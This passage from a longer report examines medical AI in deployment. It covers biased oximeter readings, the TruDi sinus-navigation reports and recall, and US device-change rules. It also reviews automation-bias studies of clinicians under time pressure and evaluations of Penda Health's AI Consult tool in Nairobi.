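The error also affects any model that uses the reading as an input. Suppose a model that predicts deterioration raises a patient's risk score when oxygen saturation falls below 90%. If the true value is 87% but the oximeter shows 92%, the model doesn't raise the score, and a patient who needs attention appears to be at lower risk. Averaging several readings reduces random noise, which pushes readings both up and down, but this error tends to go in one direction, so the average of ten readings can be as wrong as a single one.

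A hospital can find the problem by comparing oximeter readings with oxygen measured in arterial blood, separately for patients with darker and lighter skin. A check on signal quality won't reveal it, and neither will a test at another hospital that uses similar oximeters.

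## A sinus-surgery navigation system after a software change

Like an oximeter that reads too high on darker skin, a surgical navigation system can be wrong while its display looks normal. Sinus surgeons work through the nostrils, where thin bone separates their instruments from the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. A navigation system shows them where the instrument's tip is on a scan of the patient's head, and an error of a few millimetres can matter.

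Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched the TruDi Navigation System in 2018 and added machine-learning software to it in September 2021. The FDA then received many more reports of malfunctions and injuries. Whether the new software caused any of these problems is disputed, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

### How the system locates an instrument

The FDA's January 2020 clearance of TruDi's second version describes how the system works. The patient has a CT or MRI scan before the operation. In the operating room, an emitter pad produces a weak magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgical team also uses a probe to record points on the patient's face so that the software can align the scan with the patient's head, a step called registration. An icon on the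 scan then shows the tip's position, which updates ten times a second.

Registration errors can grow with depth. If the scan is misaligned by a small angle θ (in radians), a point at distance d from the centre of rotation appears about d × θ from its true place. An error of one degree (0.0175 radians) shifts a point 80 mm away by about 1.4 mm. A match that looks good on the face can therefore be noticeably worse at the back of the sinuses.

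Tracking adds its own errors. Metal near the patient can distort the magnetic field, and the software needs the right dimensions for each instrument to locate its tip relative to the sensor. A tracker on the forehead compensates for head movement, but if the tracker slips, the software will correct for head movement that didn't happen. The scan also shows the anatomy as it was before the surgeon removed any tissue.

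When the company compared version 2 with a precise robot on the bench, the average position error was 0.55 mm. In a simulated operation that included registration, it was 1.1 mm, within the 2 mm specification. The company also tested the system on cadavers, but the FDA cleared it without clinical data, so these figures don't show how often larger errors occur in real operations.

### What the 2021 software did

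Acclarent (2021) announced two features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, and the system can then alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

As described, the icon's position depends on the magnetic tracking and the registration, which the system already had, and not on either feature. A labelling error could still contribute to an injury. If TruSeg drew the edge of a structure in the wrong place, the alert might come too late, and a surgeon who relied on alerts might assume from the silence that the instrument was at a safe distance. But a report that an instrument appeared in the wrong position points first to the tracking or registration, or to some other change in the software.

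### The reports and the two strokes

In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before it gained AI features, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After that change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, which are unconfirmed, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull.

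Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas. In June 2022, Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough had the same procedure in May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent added AI as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Even if that is true, the importance of the 80% figure depends on what the company was measuring. For example, 80% accuracy in labelling anatomy would not mean that the system showed the instrument in the wrong position 20% of the time.

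The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time, performed both operations. The cases may therefore share other features of technique or equipment, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device. Court orders keep much of the supporting material confidential, and Reuters could not verify the allegations.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. The FDA's 2020 clearance lists Biosense Webster (Israel), another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. Integra is right that such reports can't establish a cause. But many of them allege that the system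 showed a wrong position on the screen, which an investigator with the system's logs could check.

Ralph tried to question Acclarent under oath before suing. A trial court allowed it, but the Texas Court of Appeals overturned the order in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024). Yeary (2024), writing on a blog that generally sides with device makers, explains that the petition contained no factual allegations to justify the request. Ralph had already obtained evidence from the surgeon and from the company that monitored the patient's nerves during the operation, and had called it "inconclusive" about the cause.

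Both suits were still open in February 2026, according to Reuters. Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the two sides in such a case to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The court and the allegations match Fernihough's suit. If it is the same case, the dispute suggests that a decision on what caused the stroke was still some way off.

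### Does a rise from eight to 100 show that the system got worse?

The two periods differ in length. Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in a little over four years is about 24 a year. The yearly rate therefore rose about ninefold, less than the twelvefold rise in the total.

A failure rate also depends on how many operations surgeons performed with the system and what share of failures someone reported:

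Failure rate = reports ÷ (operations × share of failures reported)

Neither number is public for either period. In the example below, only the report counts are real.

| Scenario | Reports | Operations | Share of failures reported | Failures | Failures per 1,000 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 8 | 10,000 | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| After, higher rate | 100 | 25,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 40 |
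| After, equal rate | 100 | 50,000 | 25% | 400 | 8 |
| After, lower rate | 100 | 50,000 | 50% | 200 | 4 |

For the failure rate to have stayed the same, annual operations multiplied by the share of failures reported would have to rise about ninefold, for instance through 3.6 times as many operations and 2.5 times as much reporting. That is possible for a product that launched in 2018 and whose early years included the pandemic, when hospitals cancelled planned operations. A 2023 recall notice listed 141 units in commerce, but estimating growth would also require a comparable figure for 2020 and the number of operations per unit.

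Reporting may well have changed too. Hospitals don't have to tell the FDA about malfunctions that injure nobody, so the count depends partly on how alert hospitals are to a problem. The 2023 notice could have prompted some reports by asking customers to report any further trouble with the affected equipment, and lawsuits can prompt reports too. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

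Injuries are harder to overlook than malfunctions, so they may be a better guide. There was one injury report before the change, and at least ten people were injured after it. Assume that neither the risk nor the reporting changed. If surgeons had performed the same number of operations every year, a split of 11 injuries at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If they had performed three times as many operations a year in the later period, it would occur about a third of the time. The injury figures are therefore reason for suspicion, but growth in sales alone could explain them.

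Even a proven rise in the failure rate would not show that machine learning caused it. Establishing the cause would require each report to include the software version, the instrument, the size of the position error and whether TruSeg or TruPath was in use. Comparing hospitals that had installed the new software with hospitals still running the old version, over the same months, would give much stronger evidence than comparing two periods. The present reports justify such an investigation, but they are not good evidence that AI made TruDi less safe.

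### The 2023 recall

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) documents a fault that shows more clearly how a software change can create a hazard. The fault affected two models of curette, an instrument for scraping tissue. With software version 2.3.1, the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The notice warned of longer operations, fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using these curettes with the system until they installed version 2.3.2. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI.

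The recalled fault doesn't readily explain the two strokes, because it affected curettes and both patients had balloon procedures. The recall does show that new software for this system could display an instrument in the wrong place on the screen. Some of the 100 reports may describe this fault. If so, part of the increase came from a software change unrelated to machine learning.

An update to a system already in use creates a new deployment condition, even if the hospital, the surgeons and the patients stay the same. The danger in the recall came from a particular combination of software and instrument, so experience with the same curette on other software did not guarantee safety. Surgeons also carry over the trust they built up with the old version. To trace a fault, a hospital needs to know which version ran in each operation. After an update, it would be sensible to check every supported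 instrument against a known point before using it on a patient.

### How American rules treat a change

TruDi reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA (2018) cleared the first version in March 2018. After clearance, a company needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The company itself makes the initial judgement. If it decides that a change doesn't qualify, it records its reasons in its own files and releases the update.

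It is unclear whether Acclarent sought a new FDA clearance for the AI features launched in 2021. In July 2023 the FDA cleared version 3 of the software by comparison with version 2. The clearance summary lists manual editing of the anatomical labels and a 3D view of the route as enhancements, so version 2 presumably already had basic forms of both features. The recall record lists software 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance, which predates the AI launch. The company may therefore have decided that the features needed no new clearance, but the record doesn't rule out a separate submission. According to Yeary, Acclarent had offered Ralph a sworn statement on whether the FDA had approved the AI component, but Ralph would accept the information only in a deposition.

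Version 3 went through a "Special" 510(k) and took 28 days, according to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*. This faster route is for companies that modify their own devices and can check the changes with established methods. The FDA again required no clinical data.

Comparing each software version only with recent ones can hide a gradual decline in accuracy. In simulated use, the average position error was 0.63 mm for the first version, 1.1 mm for the second and 1.2 mm for the third. All three are well within the 2 mm specification, and differences between the tests may explain the increase. But a reviewer who compared only the second and third versions would see an increase of 0.1 mm and miss that the error had nearly doubled since the first.

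Companies can now also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, more than a year after the TruDi launch. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

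For a feature like TruSeg, a plan might allow retraining on images from new types of CT scanner. It could set a maximum error for the edge of each labelled structure and require a test on scans the developers had not used for training. If an update failed the test, the company could not release it under the plan. Adding a route planner to a system without one would probably fall outside the plan and need its own assessment. The FDA did not authorise such a plan with version 3.

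When the FDA approves changes in advance, it makes the important decisions while reviewing the plan, and the plan's quality depends on its tests. A plan that just checked labels on stored scans would have missed the curette fault, which appeared only when the new software tracked a particular instrument. Reviewing plans well also takes specialists, and the FDA has lost many of them. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Their work included trying to make devices' models fail and checking whether performance declined over time. The government says the FDA is still recruiting and applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

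## Clinicians using AI advice under time pressure

With most medical AI systems, a clinician makes the final decision and is supposed to notice when the output is wrong. In experiments, clinicians catch some wrong outputs but accept many others, and they sometimes abandon their own correct judgements. There is little evidence that time pressure makes this worse, although it seems obvious that it would.

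Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. A clinician may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The participants read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI and six with a model's predictions, and in three of those six the researchers used a deliberately and systematically biased model. About half the clinicians,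 chosen at random, also saw images meant to explain what the model had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations may have helped a little (a difference of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2), but they clearly did not remove the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

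If a share p of patients gets biased advice, these figures imply that average accuracy changes by roughly 2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p points, which is zero when p is about 0.20. A model whose bias affects only very old patients might therefore raise average accuracy across a whole hospital but lower it on a geriatric ward.

Explaining AI advice may do little to improve clinicians' accuracy, even when the advice is mostly good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

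The largest drops come from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
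| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. It is uncertain how many of these errors the AI's suggestions caused. The radiologists did not also read the mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, and they might have misjudged some of them anyway.

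A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI hasn't necessarily followed its advice, because doctors and AI often get the same cases wrong. Measuring the effect of the advice therefore requires a comparison with consultations in which doctors didn't see it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made this comparison in Spain. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every simulated consultation, but doctors saw them in only about half. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

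A newer mammography study, by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, did include unaided reading. Ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. Their serious mistakes with the tool were errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But on normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

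Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less scrutiny of the missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change can hardly explain a 32-point fall. Perhaps readers looked at the cancer and took the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The study was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see.

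### Faulty advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer in fluent medical prose, so its mistakes may be harder to spot than a misplaced mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given error-free suggestions. All of the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which evidently did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

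The newest such trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. To counter automation bias, a randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

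The trial shows that a warning can help, though the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. It doesn't show how much harm the errors did, because both groups received them. The warning also depends on the three other models detecting the mistake. If they make the same mistake, the doctor may see a green light next to wrong advice.

Checking an AI's sources can fail in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

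In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The doctors who saw support had read the sources, as careful users should, and the sources seem to have persuaded them. However, the numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been more plausible.

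### How often the advice is wrong

Experiments like these need plenty of wrong advice to measure its effect. Half of the AI cases in Jabbour and colleagues' study used the biased model, and 12 of Dratsch and colleagues' last 40 suggestions were wrong. A good system in a familiar setting makes fewer mistakes, so fewer decisions are at risk:

Harmful reversals per decision = share of decisions with wrong advice × share of those in which the clinician gives up a right answer

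*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Its wrong answer led a pathologist into an error in 12 of those 120 readings (10%), or about one in 440 of all readings.

If distribution shift made the same system wrong 20% of the time at a hospital, pathologists with the same tendency to defer to it would make about one harmful reversal in 50 readings. That tendency might change, because pathologists could become more suspicious of a system that often made visible mistakes. They get little practice in catching errors when a system is almost always right.

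### Ten seconds per image

If clinicians need time to catch an error in AI advice, a shorter deadline should make them follow wrong advice more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make this estimate, quickly and by eye, because some genetic tests are reliable only when a sample contains enough tumour.

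Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate shown. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An expert "gave way" if their estimate for an image was correct in the first round but wrong in the second, when the AI's estimate was also wrong.

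| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert gave way to wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average error in all estimates without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error in all estimates with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The experts gave way to wrong AI advice about 7% of the time, both with and without time pressure. With so few cases, though, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. As a measure of automation bias, the 7% understates how often the experts gave way when the advice was wrong, because it is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. But some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without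 any AI. The experiment can't show how many, because no group repeated the task unaided.

When the experts did defer to the AI, their estimates were on average 8.4 points further from the truth under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues read this as more severe automation bias, but they report only descriptive statistics for it. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. If the cases are treated as independent, the gap is only about 1.35 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

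The better evidence concerns how far the experts moved towards the AI across all images. The weight in the table comes from a model that treats the final estimate as a mixture:

Final estimate ≈ (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%. With a weight of 0.41, the final estimate is about 28%, and with 0.48 it is just under 30%. A separate measure of reliance also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54, and that difference was statistically significant. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the earlier report of the experiment, shows the same measure rising from 0.58 to 0.65 in the cases where experts gave way. So hurried experts relied on the AI somewhat more, but the shift was small and didn't measurably increase the number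 of wrong decisions.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied confirmation bias in the same 28 experts, here meaning the tendency to rely more on the AI when it agrees with one's own mistake. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency, possibly because people in a hurry take the AI's number into account without comparing it much with their own.

Studies outside medicine have found conflicting effects of time pressure on reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which it increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), over-reliance rose only marginally under time pressure when people answered first and then saw the advice. The same paper cites an experiment in which people with less time to reconsider usually relied on the advice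 less. This is plausible because considering advice takes time, and someone in a hurry may keep their first answer.

The common claim that busy clinicians let more AI errors through therefore rests on little direct evidence. The pathology experiment is small, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown poorly imitates the pressure of a laboratory, which comes from a backlog of specimens. A countdown also can't reproduce tiredness or interruptions, which could matter more than the time available for each image.

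### Repeated alerts and prompts

Field studies of workload mostly describe clinicians ignoring a system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the same ones recurred. They also cite a 2026 colonoscopy study by Huang and colleagues, in which software prompted doctors to look at possible growths in the bowel. The doctors responded less to repeated prompts as a sequence of procedures went on. Sebin and Karaman Sebin don't give the size of either decline.

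Responding to fewer alerts over time can be reasonable. If most alerts are false, as with many sepsis alerts, a clinician who ignores more of them may lose little and save time for other patients. But the clinician may also ignore the few that matter. Having another staff member screen the alerts first reduces the number that reach doctors, but shifts the work to that person.

Readers spend time even on prompts they dismiss. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more. Over 100 such cases, the extra nine seconds would total 15 minutes. Some of the difference may come from the images, since complicated images probably get more prompts and would take longer to read anyway.

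Cusacovich and colleagues tested whether recent workload changed the benefit of AI in their simulation. The benefit seemed smaller when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The simulation involved 13 doctors working from home, so the result is at most a reason to test the question in a real clinic.

A radiologist who has learned to dismiss most of an AI tool's marks may still feel reassured when it marks nothing. Lowering the alert threshold would reduce false reassurance because the tool would miss fewer cancers, but it would also produce more false marks, which would make radiologists more likely to ignore them.

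### Remedies

One proposal is to withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias, but they don't say by how much. The Nottingham results suggest that readers may take a blank screen as an all-clear. The system should therefore show when it is withholding advice, and the clinician then needs time to judge the case unaided. When a system declines difficult cases, someone else has to handle them, as happened in the Thai eye clinics.

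Another option is to ask for the clinician's own judgement before showing the AI's advice. In support of this, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, though they were more easily misled when they saw the AI's output early. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less when the advice is generally good.

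Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough on its own. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did so and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. Answering first also can't help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of ear infections in which hardly any doctors revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Such cases accounted for two-thirds of all the errors. Answering first can also take longer. In some conditions of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, people who saw the advice at once were just as accurate and finished sooner, so busy clinicians would be tempted to skip answering first.

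According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The traffic-light trial gives some support to showing a probability, which is the only remedy here with a measured benefit from a randomised trial in which doctors received faulty advice.

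Protected time for checking has the least evidence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for it but cite no trial that measured its effect. In the pathology experiment, experts gave way to wrong advice just as often without a countdown as with one. More time probably helps most when the clinician can use it to examine the patient again or look up an earlier scan, and may not help much if the clinician only looks longer at the same image with the same wrong number beside it.

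### Whether AI saves time

AI might also relieve the pressure by making the work faster, but trials of diagnostic assistants give mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors who also had their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors spent an average of 519 seconds on a case with the model and 565 without it. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

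Consultations also took longer with the assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested, averaging 364 seconds instead of 329, an increase of 10.7%. The share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. That improvement may justify the extra half minute, but the added time still matters in a crowded surgery. The comparison favours the AI because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to consult any references. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, the assistant's manufacturer.

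The benefit seemed to depend heavily on how hard the case was. In the hardest quarter of consultations, accuracy was 44 points higher with AI, but in the easiest quarter it was about 8 points lower. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors got wrong. Still, a doctor who consulted the assistant only when unsure might get most of the benefit and spend less extra time.

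AI can also reduce the harm from time pressure, even if it saves no time. In the pathology experiment, experts with AI and a ten-second limit had an average error of 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 for experts without AI or a limit. Part of that gain may come from practice, since the AI round always came second and used the same images. But the result is still a serious argument against simply removing AI from a busy laboratory, where experts would then be working alone and in a hurry.

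## Language models used by clinicians in Kenya and by patients at home

The experiments on time pressure gave clinicians prepared cases that already contained the relevant facts. In practice, someone has to find those facts and type them in, and a language model can only work with what it receives. Incomplete input is therefore a deployment condition. The input may be less complete at home, where a worried person might type a single sentence, than in a clinic, where a trained person examines the patient and fills in a record.

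### How AI Consult fits into a visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda connected its electronic record to a language model from OpenAI and called the tool AI Consult.

In the first version, the clinician clicked a button and chose what to ask for, such as full feedback, a short summary or a management plan. The software then sent the model the visit record without the patient's name. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This limits its value as a safety check, because a clinician who has overlooked something usually sees no reason to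 ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, introduced in January 2025, which runs without a click. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow the advice. Penda wrote the instructions to trigger a red alert when vital signs are missing, so the tool also checks for gaps in its own input.

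### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 visits

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians were then using the first version of the system, which by that time also used GPT-4o. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often by recommending an unsuitable medicine or leaving out an important possible diagnosis. The reviewers rated 37 of these cases as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. In 67 cases, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final record. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

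The clinicians' own first notes were a more common source of risk. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of them (37%), and the advice reduced the risk in 118 visits (8.0% of the total). The paper's abstract says the tool fully mitigated the risk in all 118, but the detailed results count 67 as fully and 51 as partly mitigated. (It is a coincidence that 67 is also the number of harmful recommendations that reached the record.)

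58% of the harmful recommendations reached the final record, while the tool reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits that began with a safety concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. But inertia could account for much of the difference, since clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. When the researchers audited the major cases, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who changes nothing after such an endorsement ends up with harmful advice in the record, whereas good advice helps only if the clinician changes something.

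Some of the model's errors came from how clinicians in Nairobi write and where they work. The model read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is at about 1,800 metres, where slightly lower readings are expected. Invented or inaccurate content of this sort appeared in 3.4% of the answers. The review covered only requests for full feedback, which made up 15% of all requests, so the short summaries that clinicians preferred may have had a different error rate.

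### What changed when Penda coached its staff

In early 2025 Penda gave version 2 to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. At first the tool made little difference to what clinicians did. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. (For clinicians without the tool, the software logged the alerts but did not show them.)

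Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found some of the reasons. The tool answered too slowly when many people were using it at once. Some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for advice about the prescription to be of much use. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, appointed experienced users at each clinic to help colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with that of their peers.

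The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The faster software and the coaching came at around the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

One infant who arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At the time, the alerts did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

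To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the reduction in errors among clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

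The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so the evidence that coaching reduced errors is weaker than the evidence that it changed how clinicians responded to alerts.

The raters also saw only the records, not the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Clinicians were also compared by their unresolved alerts, which may have encouraged them to write notes that cleared the alerts. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% when physicians rated the visits and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may rate notes higher when clinicians have revised them in response to a language model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

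### The trial of 9,691 patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether version 2 improved patients' health. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

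Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw figures slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, but the adjusted figures favour those with it, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If the clinics with more patients in the AI group also had higher failure rates, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and is still not statistically significant, is weak evidence that the tool helps.

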